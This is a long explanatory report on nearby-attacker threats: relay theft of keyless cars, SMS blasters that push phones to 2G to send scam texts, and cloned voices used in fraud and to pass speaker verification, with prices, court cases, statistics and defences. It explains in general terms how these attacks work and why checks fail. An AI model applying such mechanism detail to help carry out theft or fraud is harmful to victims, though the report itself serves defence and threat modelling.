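Keyless car theft also needs someone near the victim, but criminals took it up anyway. Many cars unlock when the owner walks up with the key in a pocket, and start at the press of a button. A relay attack makes a car and its key respond to each other as if they were side by side, even when the key is in a house or a supermarket.

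### The 2011 demonstration

Cars with this kind of key date from 1999. Researchers had discussed relay attacks on them, but it wasn't clear whether these would work on modern cars. For *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun tested ten models from eight manufacturers and found all ten vulnerable. Nine were cars, from compacts under $30,000 to luxury models over $50,000. The tenth was an add-on system, bought for about $200 and tested only in the laboratory. The attack equipment cost between $100 and $1,000, depending on the components.

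The attack required someone to stand at the car, but the key could be up to 50 metres away and out of sight. On some models the equipment could reach a key from as far as 8 metres, so nobody had to brush against the owner. In one test the key was inside a closed building.

The designers had assumed that if a car could communicate with its key, the key must be close by. This is true unless someone relays the signals between them. Encryption doesn't prevent a relay attack, because it shows only that the key is genuine, and the attack uses the owner's real key.

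The thief can also drive away without the key. For safety reasons, a car does not stop when it loses contact with its key, and none of the tested cars stopped. The theft leaves no broken glass, and any log would show that the owner's key opened the door. Francillon and colleagues warned that owners might have trouble proving that someone else had taken the car.

In the two-stage model, a relay attack delivers nearly all of the target's value at the first stage, because the thief leaves with the car. A thief who secretly opens a garage door still has to find something inside worth taking. Car thieves could also sell into an existing trade in stolen cars and parts. These advantages probably explain much of the difference between relay attacks and inaudible voice commands, which were just as cheap and also needed someone nearby.

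It is hard to say how long criminals took to copy the method, and relay theft may be older than the demonstration. One of the owners who asked the researchers to test a car had recently lost a similar one to thieves, though the paper does not report how they took it. By 2022/23 at the latest, thefts that exploited keyless systems were common enough to appear in national statistics.

### From $1,000 to $22

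The published price of the equipment later fell much further. *‘Relay Hack’ Lets Thieves Steal Cars Using $22 of Electronics* (Edelstein, 2017) describes two more demonstrations. In 2016, researchers at ADAC, the German motoring association, tested 24 vehicles with equipment they said was worth $225. A year later, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 extended a key's range by up to 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) with a pair of devices that cost $22 in total.

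These prices are only rough evidence of a decline. ADAC's $225 was within the range that Francillon and colleagues had given five years earlier, and Qihoo 360 tested only two models, a BYD and a Chevrolet, although the supplier of their keyless systems also sold to makers of cars for the American market. The prices also leave out the researchers' time and knowledge. But by 2017 the cost of parts could hardly have deterred anyone otherwise ready to steal a car.

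### Why thieves would pay £20,000

In 2025, criminals were apparently paying about a thousand times as much. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k* relayed a BBC report on price lists and instruction videos for theft devices, which sellers offered for up to €25,000 (£22,000). The sellers said the devices could open luxury cars such as Lamborghinis.

| Year | Who gave the price | Price | What it bought | Tested on |
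|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Francillon and colleagues | $100–$1,000 | Research equipment | 10 models |
| 2016 | ADAC | $225 | Research equipment | 24 vehicles |
| 2017 | Qihoo 360 | $22 | Research equipment | 2 models |
| 2025 | Criminal sellers | Up to £22,000 | A finished device | No published test |

The last row gives a different kind of price, because buyers are presumably paying for a commoditised attack, with reliability, range and ease of use. Researchers can borrow a car, adjust their equipment and try again, and their result is important even if the attack works only from close up. In the 2011 tests, the distance at which the simplest equipment could reach a key varied from 10 centimetres to about 2.5 metres, depending on the model, and one car's alarm went off in several trials. A thief on a driveway at night may not know how the device works, and needs it to work the first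 time, from far enough away, on whatever car is there.

Thieves may also pay for a device that is disguised. Many theft devices look like Bluetooth speakers or handheld game consoles, according to Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests vehicle security. Insurance Edge published the centre's comments after Parliament passed a law against the devices.

The break-even formula shows why a gang might choose the expensive device. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs £100 in labour and risk and that a stolen car brings the gang £1,000. A home-made device that works on 30% of attempts earns an average of £200 per attempt (0.3 × £1,000 − £100). A bought device that works on 90% earns £800, and the extra £600 per attempt covers its £22,000 price after 37 attempts. Neil Thomas, a stolen-vehicle recovery expert whom Auto Express quotes from the BBC report, says that gangs may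 be stealing ten cars a week. At that rate, a gang would recover the price in less than a month, while someone who stole only one car would not recover it.

Thomas adds that organised groups often share the devices, which spreads the cost further. "Criminals are paying huge sums, but they'll make those sums back," he told the BBC. He presumably learns most about thefts where someone tried to recover the car, so his estimate may describe the busiest professional gangs better than car thieves in general.

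The £22,000 figure also has weaknesses. It was the highest advertised price, and an advertisement doesn't show that anybody paid it. Some of the devices on sale may also have used methods other than a relay. Cheaper devices exist. *Don’t leave your car keys by the front door* (Mann, 2026) reported that thieves around Baltimore were using inexpensive devices to copy keys or capture their signals.

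For a threat model, the price of parts is roughly the least an attacker with the skill has to spend, and the market price is what an attacker without the skill has to pay, so both are worth recording. If sellers can really get £22,000 for a device, their customers must expect to earn more than that from using it, so a high market price is not reassuring.

### How many thefts

The usual estimate for England and Wales is that offenders manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts. Jacques (2025), in *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned*, traces this figure to the 2022/23 Crime Survey, which asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced. The figure covers more than relay theft, since it would include blocking the signal so that a car never locks. Victims may also be guessing, because an owner who finds an empty driveway and still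 has both keys can reasonably suspect an electronic theft but seldom knows which kind.

The Metropolitan Police's estimate for London is higher, at about 60%, but it refers to "signal jammers". A jammer blocks a signal and a relay extends one, although officials and journalists often call both devices jammers. The two percentages may therefore count different things, and we can't tell from either how many thefts were relay attacks.

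Jacques's figure of 732,000 incidents of vehicle-related theft in the year to September 2024 is the wrong total to apply the 40% to, because it includes thefts from vehicles. The RAC, a motoring organisation, cited government statistics showing that thieves took an average of 370 vehicles a day, or about 135,000 a year. If the 40% applied to those, there would be about 54,000 electronic thefts a year. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods and may have been counted differently.

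Thatcham Research says that vehicle thefts recorded by police have fallen by 79% over 30 years, and that the casual thieves and joyriders of the 1980s and 1990s have almost disappeared. Better security made modern cars too difficult for amateurs to steal, but it did not stop people who could buy a way round it. Thatcham Research says that organised gangs, which have specialist equipment and international logistics, now account for most thefts in the UK.

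### Newer keys and older cars

In 2011, Francillon and colleagues suggested that owners keep the key in a metal-lined case or take out its battery, though either would be less convenient. They also suggested that manufacturers change the software so that locking the car with the button on the key turned off keyless entry until the owner pressed the button to unlock it. As a lasting solution, they proposed that the car measure the key's actual distance.

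Better keys arrived slowly. In 2021, BMW announced keys that use ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, and promised that they would resist relay attacks, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on keyless cars (Bianchi, Brighente and colleagues, 2025). Some newer keys also contain motion sensors and stop responding after lying still, which protects a car while its key is on a table but not while it is in the pocket of someone who is walking. Thatcham Research recommends both technologies but doesn't say how much either adds to the price of a car.

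Bianchi and colleagues doubt that newer technology will end the problem. They collected more than 35 attacks on keyless systems since 2005, along with 13 defences, and found that some keys still use old encryption with known weaknesses. They also warn that phone apps and web services for opening cars give attackers new options.

Thatcham Research has found in insurers' data that, as newer cars become harder to steal electronically, criminals are concentrating on those between five and nine years old. In 2026, these cars date from about 2017 to 2021, so even the oldest were built roughly six years after the Zurich demonstration. The age of the targets could have other causes, such as demand for parts, and the data cover electronic theft in general. Still, if Thatcham Research is right, improving the security of new cars moved part of the risk to people who already owned older ones.

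Those owners can buy a shielded pouch, but they have to know they need one, use it every day and remember the spare key. A public demonstration in 2011 showed that a key can respond without being nearby, but carmakers were still building cars that assumed otherwise, and those cars would stay on the road for many years. The maker of an assistant has an advantage because it can change much of the product remotely, but it can't change the microphones in speakers already sold without paying to replace them. If its threat model covers only the launch, it may fix the next model but not the old one, which can still unlock doors.

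### Banning the devices

Britain has also tried to make the equipment harder to get. Jacques explains that police could previously prosecute someone for handling a theft device only if they could prove its use in a particular crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess, import, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an electronic device in circumstances that give reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use it to steal a vehicle or its contents. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

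Under the Act, an accused person has to produce enough evidence to raise a defence, for example that he or she is a locksmith, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Jacques reported that the owner of a device would have to prove a legitimate purpose, which would be a heavier burden.

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but its offences covering keyless theft devices take effect only when a minister makes regulations to start them. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*, published that month, and *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from NVCRP, a partnership of police and manufacturers, both said that possession was already illegal. In July, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, explained that only some of the Act was in force, and an accompanying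 table listed the measures on vehicle-theft devices among those yet to start. One power that had started, on 29 June, allows officers to enter premises without a warrant to recover stolen goods that they have tracked electronically. The government has made further commencement regulations since July, so the device offences may now be in force.

It is too early to tell whether the ban works. The National Police Chiefs' Council predicts that it could have a significant impact alongside efforts to stop gangs disposing of stolen cars, but the council worked with the government on the legislation.

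Thatcham Research welcomed the Act but expects gangs to adapt, and it points out that many of the websites selling these devices operate from abroad and pose as suppliers to locksmiths. Some of the tools also have legitimate uses. *Police warn of new method for car thieves across tri-state area* (Thompson, 2026) reported that thieves around New York were using key-programming devices that shops normally use to make spare keys. Because the ban depends on suspicious circumstances, it can spare such shops but can't remove the tools from the market.

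A higher price may not deter a busy gang either. In the invented example, doubling the device's price to £44,000 would raise the number of attempts needed to justify buying it from 37 to 74, which is about seven weeks' work. A greater risk of arrest would add to the cost of each attempt, but that cost would have to rise from £100 to £900 before the thefts became unprofitable. The Act may work better against people who are just starting out, or against sellers within reach of British police. Thatcham Research also wants to make stolen cars and parts less valuable, partly by using cars' internet connections to disable them remotely after a theft. That would reduce the thief's gain whatever device he used, although the remote system would need its own careful threat model.

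## Fake mobile phone masts: from police surveillance to mass fraud

Someone driving a fake mobile phone mast around a city has to get near the victims, as a relay thief does, but can reach thousands of them instead of taking one car at a time. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre has warned that some of these devices reach every phone within 1,000 metres, as TechSpot's *Criminals are driving fake cell towers through cities to blast out scam texts* reported.

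Phones switch between masts automatically, partly based on signal strength. A fake mast imitates a real one and offers nearby phones a stronger signal. This works best under 2G, the mobile standard from the 1990s, because a 2G phone cannot check whether a mast belongs to a genuine network. Newer standards add this check, but a fake mast can often push a phone back to 2G. The person running the mast can then identify and track the phone, as police wanted to do, or send it texts under somebody else's name, which is more useful to fraudsters. An SMS blaster is a portable fake mast built to send texts.

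### What the equipment has cost

American police often call their fake masts Stingrays, after a popular model. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016), the Justice Department had 310 of the devices and spent more than $71 million on the technology in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. That comes to about $229,000 each, though some of the money may have gone to upgrades or to devices since retired. The Miami Herald, citing the House report, gave a price range of $41,500 to $500,000.

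Researchers built fake masts for much less. In July 2010, Kristin Paget demonstrated a home-made 2G one at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Mayer (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer* that researchers' prototypes cost thousands of dollars and could cover a large indoor space.

Criminals in China had found even cheaper fake masts by then. *Lies in the Air* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a price of $700, citing a 2014 report by Qihoo 360, the firm that later demonstrated the $22 car relay. But Light Reading's *Fraudsters Cash In on China's Fake Basestations*, apparently from 2016, priced one at about 50,000 yuan, or $7,670. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, reports a current estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 from the security specialist Roger Piqueras Jover. In TechRadar's *Smishing's evolution*, the head of industry security at GSMA,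 the mobile operators' trade body, says criminals can buy one on the dark web for the price of a laptop.

The largest drop in price, from what police paid to what criminals paid, had happened by 2014. Prices have shown no clear trend since then. The figures come without specifications, so a cheaper device may simply have had a shorter range. Some criminals may have paid hardly anything. *Inside SMS Spoofing* (Mateo, Macababbad and Amparo, 2026) reports evidence that small networks in the Philippines are using equipment from offshore gambling companies that have closed.

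Criminals may not have needed the 2010 demonstration either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that criminals had been sending spam from fake masts for over a decade, so the first cases would date from around 2010 or earlier.

### Mass fraud in China

*FBS-Radar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that Chinese users received 2.9 billion messages from fake masts in 2013, 4.2 billion in 2014 and 5.7 billion in 2015. The Register reported in March 2014 that police suspected a single group of sending more than 200 million messages (*Chinese cops cuff 1,500 in fake base station spam raid*).

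At these volumes the price of the device hardly matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite reports that a $700 device could send 60,000 to 150,000 messages and bring in $1,400 a day, so it would pay for itself in half a day, not counting the car and driver. Light Reading reports lower earnings of a few thousand yuan a day, which would still recover 50,000 yuan in two or three weeks.

Victims lost far more than the senders earned. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite losses of $3.13 billion from 590,000 reported incidents in 2015. With 5.7 billion messages that year, this works out to about 55 cents lost per message and one reported incident for every 9,700 messages. Senders earned only one or two cents per message. The loss and earnings figures come from different sources, so the gap is approximate, but it makes sense if senders mostly deliver messages for other people, who collect the money from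 the victims.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found signs of such an arrangement in 279,000 messages that a security app detected between December 2018 and March 2019. Of the 20 leading WeChat accounts that the messages gave as contacts, 12 each served several unrelated businesses, as if one person were answering enquiries for all of them. The researchers infer at least three layers: the businesses that want customers or victims, the people who handle replies, and the people who send the messages. They call this speculation because the messages were their only evidence. Court cases have since provided more evidence about the senders.

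### The people who drive the masts

City of London Police described one such case in a statement of June 2026. Ruichen Xiong had come to Britain as a student and run up large gambling debts, which he was told he could repay by driving. Di Li arranged access to the blaster, helped obtain a car and helped with Xiong's living costs. Li and others coordinated the work remotely and gave Xiong routes and timings. Police caught Xiong driving in north London with the device running, and officers nearby received texts purportedly from the tax authority. Li told the jury that the device was for advertising and that he was a middleman for somebody in China.

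The two Singapore drivers were in a similar position. Alkhatib (2026), in *Man who drove around S’pore with ‘blaster device’*, reported that Ong Kak Seng owed about 80,000 ringgit to unlicensed moneylenders. A man he knew only as "Bai Ge" offered him 1,000 ringgit (S$311) a day and taught him to set up the equipment. A friend told Lie Dao Jing, a delivery driver, about the job and trained him. According to Alkhatib's later report, *2nd man who drove around S’pore with ‘blaster device’*, Lie sent hourly updates to a "boss", who wanted 10,000 messages a day. AsiaOne's *WhatsApp blaster phishing messages case* (2026) adds that Lie was told to drive where many people read Mandarin. Other people had built the fraudulent web page that collected victims' WhatsApp logins.

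Toronto police charged three men after an investigation that began in November 2025. The police have published less about what each man did, but *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests*, Fanfair's article for the force, gives the most detail on disruption.

| Case | Published scale | Known harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Li | – | – | 48 months in prison for supplying the equipment, with 24 months for conspiracy at the same time (June 2026) |
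| Toronto, three men | Tens of thousands of phones connected | Over 13 million network disruptions | 44 charges; arrests in March and April 2026 |
| Singapore, Ong | Over 10,500 messages; 31,000 phones in range | One loss of over S$1,800 | 21 months in prison and a S$1,500 fine (September 2026) |
| Singapore, Lie | Over 11,000 messages | – | 16 months in prison and a S$6,000 fine (December 2026) |

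None of these drivers had to know how a phone network works. The manufacturer had built that knowledge into the device, which a phone app controlled, and the organisers supplied the rest. The skill rating for this attack should therefore reflect what the driver needed, which was some training and a willingness to spend all day in traffic. M3AAWG warns that some hired "runners" may not know what they are carrying.

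The organisers also paid other people to risk arrest, and that pay is part of the marginal cost. Ong was promised almost ten times what a driver in Malaysia normally earns, and he knew from this that the work was illegal. Lie was promised about twice his usual income. Someone in debt may take that risk for quite little money. A threat model may therefore be wrong to assume that attackers will be deterred by the fear of getting caught near the scene, since they can hire someone else to be there.

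The Singapore operations don't look profitable, though. Ong sent an average of about 284 messages a day for 37 days. If he received his full promised pay, his labour alone cost about S$11,500, or S$1.10 per message, against one known loss of S$1,800. Lie averaged about 314 messages a day, roughly 3% of his target. In Bangkok, TechSpot cites reports of a single device sending 100,000 texts an hour. At that rate, Lie would have met his daily target in six minutes. The court figures may include only the messages that investigators could prove, some victims may not have reported losses, and stolen WhatsApp accounts may have been worth something to the organisers. Still, advertised capacity is evidently a poor guide to how many messages a hired driver sends.

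The Toronto case involved disrupted phone service as well as fraud. A phone that connects to a fake mast loses its real network, if only briefly, and police warned that this could interfere with emergency calls. The figure of 13 million disruptions is hard to interpret. Even if "tens of thousands" meant 99,000 phones, each would have been disrupted over 130 times, so the count presumably includes repeated failures or phones that never received a text. CTV News' *Toronto police to provide update on cybercrime probe* reported that the charges include mischief as well as fraud. People who ignored the scam message could still have lost their network, a harm that a threat model counting only stolen money would miss.

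### Why network filters miss the messages

Mobile operators can filter only messages that pass through their networks, and a blaster sends its texts directly to the phone. "It is off-net, so we cannot see it," Garrett Silao, chief information security officer at the Philippine operator Globe, told Mateo and colleagues.

Silao sees the blasters as a response to earlier defences, such as the blocking of messages that contained links. Something similar may have happened in China, where commercial bulk-texting services check customers' identities and the legality of the content, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues. This could be why blasters took so long to spread, since a scammer who can still send links from an ordinary SIM card has little reason to hire someone to drive a blaster around. According to Jover, there were no reports of them outside mainland China until 2022, at least eight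 years after Chinese police began making mass arrests. When a defender closes an easy route, it is therefore worth reconsidering the harder ones that the threat model excluded.

The false messages can also be unusually convincing. A woman in Manila, whom Mateo and colleagues call Marie, received a text about expiring reward points in the same thread as genuine messages from her bank. The link led to a page with a 55-peso shipping fee. She later received a bill for more than 19,000 pesos, and the bank held her responsible because she had entered a one-time password, a code meant to prove that she had approved the payment.

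### The cost of keeping 2G

Zhang, Liu and colleagues advised mobile operators to abandon 2G, which they expected to eliminate the threat. Jover points out that closing the networks is not enough, because a phone that still supports 2G will try to connect to a fake 2G mast even if there are no real ones left. He considers people in the United States still vulnerable even though the major operators there have closed their 2G networks, but he said that nobody had reported a blaster fraud in the country.

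The weakness therefore persists partly because phone makers keep new phones compatible with old networks. This helps people travelling where 2G is the only service, but it exposes people who never need 2G to the same risk. The maker of an assistant faces a similar choice when deciding whether to keep an insecure connection method so that older locks or speakers keep working. Owners of newer devices may also be exposed unless the maker limits the old method to the products that need it.

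In 2018, MeriTalk reported that Charles Clancy of Virginia Tech had told Congress that simple software updates could give phones a switch for turning off 2G. *Gotta Detect 'Em All* (2024) noted that Google's and Apple's measures for disabling 2G were still available only on newer devices and systems, such as Android 14 and iOS 17. Owners of older phones, like owners of older keyless cars, have to wait until they can afford a replacement.

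Turning off 2G would remove the easiest way of sending false texts, but fake masts would still be possible. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) traces the problem to the start of a connection, when even a 5G phone does not authenticate the mast.

### What operators, phone makers and users can do

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to watch their networks for signs of fake masts, such as sudden failures when phones move between masts, and to prevent their own networks from redirecting phones to 2G. It wants manufacturers to turn 2G off by default and to warn users when a message arrives over an unauthenticated connection.

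Phones can also help find the masts. Li and colleagues built a detection system into a security app with about 100 million users, mostly in China. The system compared information about the masts that phones had connected to, and could usually locate a fake one to within about 11 metres. The analysis needed only around 30 ordinary servers, whereas police sensors on street corners were too expensive to cover whole cities. Between July 2015 and June 2016, the system's data helped police arrest 455 operators and seize 1,109 devices.

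This method works only because fraudsters have to send messages. It cannot detect a mast that only listens, so it would not reveal surveillance that police or spies might carry out. The arrests may have reduced the fraud, but they did not stop it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite 110 million fake-mast messages in China in March 2016, less than a quarter of the monthly average for 2015, if the two counts are comparable.

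Users can turn off 2G where their phone allows it, though they may lose service when travelling. They can also contact a bank through its official app or website instead of following a link, and replace codes sent by text with passkeys or hardware security keys, which are harder to phish. In Britain and Canada, they can forward suspicious texts to 7726. Warnings do not always work. The app that Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied moved suspected messages into a spam folder and notified the user, but some users moved them back to the inbox. In a sample of 3,775 such messages, most advertised gambling, but 343 were phishing attempts imitating banks.

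## Cloned voices in fraud and identity checks

The fake text Marie received in Manila was convincing because it appeared in the same thread as her bank's real messages. A cloned voice, artificial speech that imitates a particular person, can make a phone call convincing in much the same way. It may fool a relative or an employee, or pass an automated voice check.

### From specialists to a $5 subscription

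It used to take a gifted mimic, or speech engineers with long recordings, to imitate a voice well enough to fool people who knew it. In 2019, an energy company lost €220,000 to criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025).

By January 2024, voice cloning was a consumer service. That month, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a 40-second call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) recounts that a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician used ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Regulators later fined the consultant $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls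 $1 million.

The samples have also become short. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 people with the same service, using two brief recordings of each. Clips in their study averaged about five seconds, so the two together probably ran to around 11 seconds for a typical person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), published in November 2026, made each clone from a single recording of a public figure, and these recordings averaged 11.6 seconds. Many people have posted that much of their speech online.

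In the break-even formula, F is now close to zero. The attacker's remaining costs are finding the right victim, keeping up the deception and getting the payment out.

### Whether listeners can tell

Both research teams played people two recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. Barrington and colleagues gave this test to 304 listeners without telling them that some voices might be artificial. Tang and Groh tested 1,290 listeners. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person".

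| Study | Two real recordings of one person | A real recording and a clone | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 (medians) | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh, 2026 (averages) | 69% | 59% | 26% |

In both studies, listeners accepted a clone roughly 85% as often as they accepted a real second recording, so the lower figure for clones in 2026 does not mean that cloning got worse. Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and a person can sound quite different from one to the next.

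Barrington and colleagues also asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or artificial. These listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning, found accuracies of 70% to 80%. Someone who judged phone calls with the same accuracy as the 300 listeners would mistake 39 out of 100 clones for real people and suspect 33 out of 100 genuine callers, so listening carefully is a weak defence.

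These listeners mostly did not know the speakers, and a mother may be better at detecting a clone of her own daughter's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises this possibility because people form detailed and robust impressions of the voices of partners and friends. Knowing the speaker only slightly may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

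Results also depend on the speaker. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals, though easier to understand. But the listeners in these experiments were not frightened. A parent who hears a child crying on a poor line has less information and much less time to think than a volunteer comparing two clear recordings.

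### Executives and families

The largest recent case has not been proven in court. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people over the theft of about $129 million (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). The indictment alleges they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and lists hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company among the victims.

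According to the indictment, an accounts employee would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then referred the employee to a lawyer, allegedly played by one of the defendants from a handwritten script. Besides the AI imitation, this tailored attack needed research, acting and bank accounts around the world.

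Some other well-known cases are hard to classify because they also involved video. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake executive, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender dials in on voice deepfake fraud in banking*. We cannot tell how much of that loss to attribute to the voice.

Scammers use a cruder version on families. A caller who sounds like a child or grandchild claims to be under arrest, injured or kidnapped, and someone posing as a lawyer or police officer then demands money. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported one such case in October.

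A clone can make these calls profitable by making them more believable, even if it saves the caller no money. Suppose each call costs $2 in labour and risk, and a deceived parent pays $3,000 (these numbers are invented). If one parent in 2,000 believes a stranger's voice, the caller loses an average of 50 cents per call. If a clone doubles the success rate to one in 1,000, the caller gains an average of $1 per call. Finding a recording of the child and the parent's number would use up some, perhaps all, of that dollar.

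### What the official figures count

Americans reported $893 million in losses in 2025 in complaints that mentioned AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). This figure does not measure losses from voice cloning specifically.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Their losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
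| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| All types of crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

The FBI gives no separate total for confirmed voice cloning within the $893 million in AI-related losses. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of those losses. Some of these schemes use celebrities' cloned voices, but others use AI to write thousands of slightly different messages. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, also includes cases where AI only wrote the emails. The FBI puts losses from family "distress" scams at over $5 million. It associates these scams with voice cloning but does not say that every caller used a clone. Distress scams and business email compromise involving AI together come to about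 $35 million, or 4% of the AI-related losses.

Secondary reports can make this even less clear. AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives voice cloning as an example of AI-related fraud, then immediately attributes $352 million of the losses to older adults. That figure covers every kind of AI-related complaint from people aged 60 and over, not only voice cloning.

Actual losses could also be much higher than reported. The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The $129 million in the New York indictment is more than four times the FBI's 2025 total for business email compromise involving AI, although it covers a longer period and includes foreign companies. The average loss in the FBI's 135 cases involving AI was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. Criminals may use AI on richer targets, or companies may investigate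 large losses more thoroughly and so discover the AI.

Many victims never report scams. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, compares $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimated losses of more than $500 billion a year. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association explained some of the reasons to a Senate committee in July (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026). Older victims may be embarrassed, or worry that relatives will doubt their ability to manage money. Others still believe the criminal and expect one more payment to solve everything.

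A victim who has read about cloning may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a sobbing stranger was a clone, and nobody can check without a recording. The figures for older victims do not show a trend either, because the FBI did not record AI involvement for them in 2023 or 2024.

Many impersonators don't need a particular voice. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks, which each identified an average of 26,196 scams in 2025 in which criminals posed as the bank. Few customers know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so any confident caller can impersonate it.

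### How a machine recognises its owner

Speaker recognition software converts a recording of the owner's speech into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. When somebody speaks later, it makes a second embedding and compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The system accepts the speaker if the score is above a chosen threshold.

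A voice check can wrongly accept somebody else (a false acceptance) or wrongly reject the owner (a false rejection). Raising the threshold for accepting a voice produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. To compare systems, researchers often use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The best four models that Tang and Groh tested had equal error rates below 2%, while another had 12%.

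Even a 2% false rejection rate can affect many customers. Bank of Ireland receives more than 11,000 calls a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. If all the callers were genuine customers and had to pass a check with that rate, about 220 a day would fail.

These error rates are for real people's voices and don't cover clones. If Tang and Groh's listeners were guarding an account, they would turn away the owner 31% of the time, let in a stranger 26% of the time, and let in a clone 59% of the time. Being stricter would keep out more clones but also more owners, because the two sound so alike.

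Some clones may fool software more easily than people. The study of accented speech found that the differences listeners heard did not show up in the embeddings once the researchers allowed for ordinary variation in each person's speech. Tang and Groh expect a typical bank system to accept clones that people would hear as someone else. They suggest training software on listeners' judgements so that it can flag those clones. This would not catch the best clones, because for 58% of those Tang and Groh tested, most listeners heard the same person.

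Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that voice clones made from very little speech easily passed commercial speaker verification. Artificial-speech detectors were unreliable against cloning methods that were new to them. An advertised low false acceptance rate is therefore evidence of protection against cloning only if the tests included clones made with recent methods.

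Voice assistants have often verified speakers less thoroughly than banks do. The phones in the laser experiments verified the speaker's voice only on the wake phrase, and Sugawara and colleagues found that even this check was often weak. Smart speakers had speaker recognition off by default. A wake-phrase check is enough to choose the right person's playlist, but not to approve a payment. These were the settings in 2019 and 2020, and makers may have changed them since. Anyone writing a threat model now should find out what the current product verifies and whether the owner has to turn that verification on.

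### Voice as one check among several

Banks adopted voice recognition partly for convenience. In 2015, the South African bank Absa promised customers faster calls and "no need for passwords", according to Biometric Update's *Absa Bank deploys voice biometrics for phone banking transactions*. By March 2023, a journalist had used a synthetic voice to get into his own bank account, as Eberle describes in *Does voice recognition have a place in modern banking?* Eberle's company sells a competing form of identification, but the test result did not depend on his opinion.

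Bank of Ireland was still introducing voice checks in May 2024. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it crazy that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, as quoted in Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics*. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, evidently disagrees. Its standard *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition*, issued in March 2026, presents machine-learning speaker recognition as a way to reduce fraud.

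The disagreement matters less if voice is only one check among several. Benda told the Senate that hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity". He described banks combining checks on the customer's device and behaviour with confirmation through a separate channel and, for risky payments, human review. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a British complaint decision, treats voice recognition at Halifax as one of several measures, and one that does not suit every customer. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the latest US federal guidelines on digital identity add requirements for detecting fake biometric data that an attacker feeds directly into a system.

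The extra checks make calls longer and give customers more to remember. BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* points out that restrictions are most disruptive for people who depend on voice authentication for accessibility.

Security questions, used in place of voice checks, can also reject genuine customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander, referred to as Georgia, who phoned her longtime bank to discuss her statements. She could not answer the security questions, lost access to online banking and said the experience made her feel like a scammer. Security questions also offer little protection against a former partner, who may know the answers and have years of voice messages to clone.

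The expert whom Arshad interviewed recommends that families use a safe word. A safe word is free, but relatives have to agree on it beforehand and remember to ask for it when somebody they love seems to be in danger. Benda advises verifying the story through a trusted channel, for instance by hanging up and calling the relative's usual number.

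## Hidden instructions in web pages and messages read by AI agents

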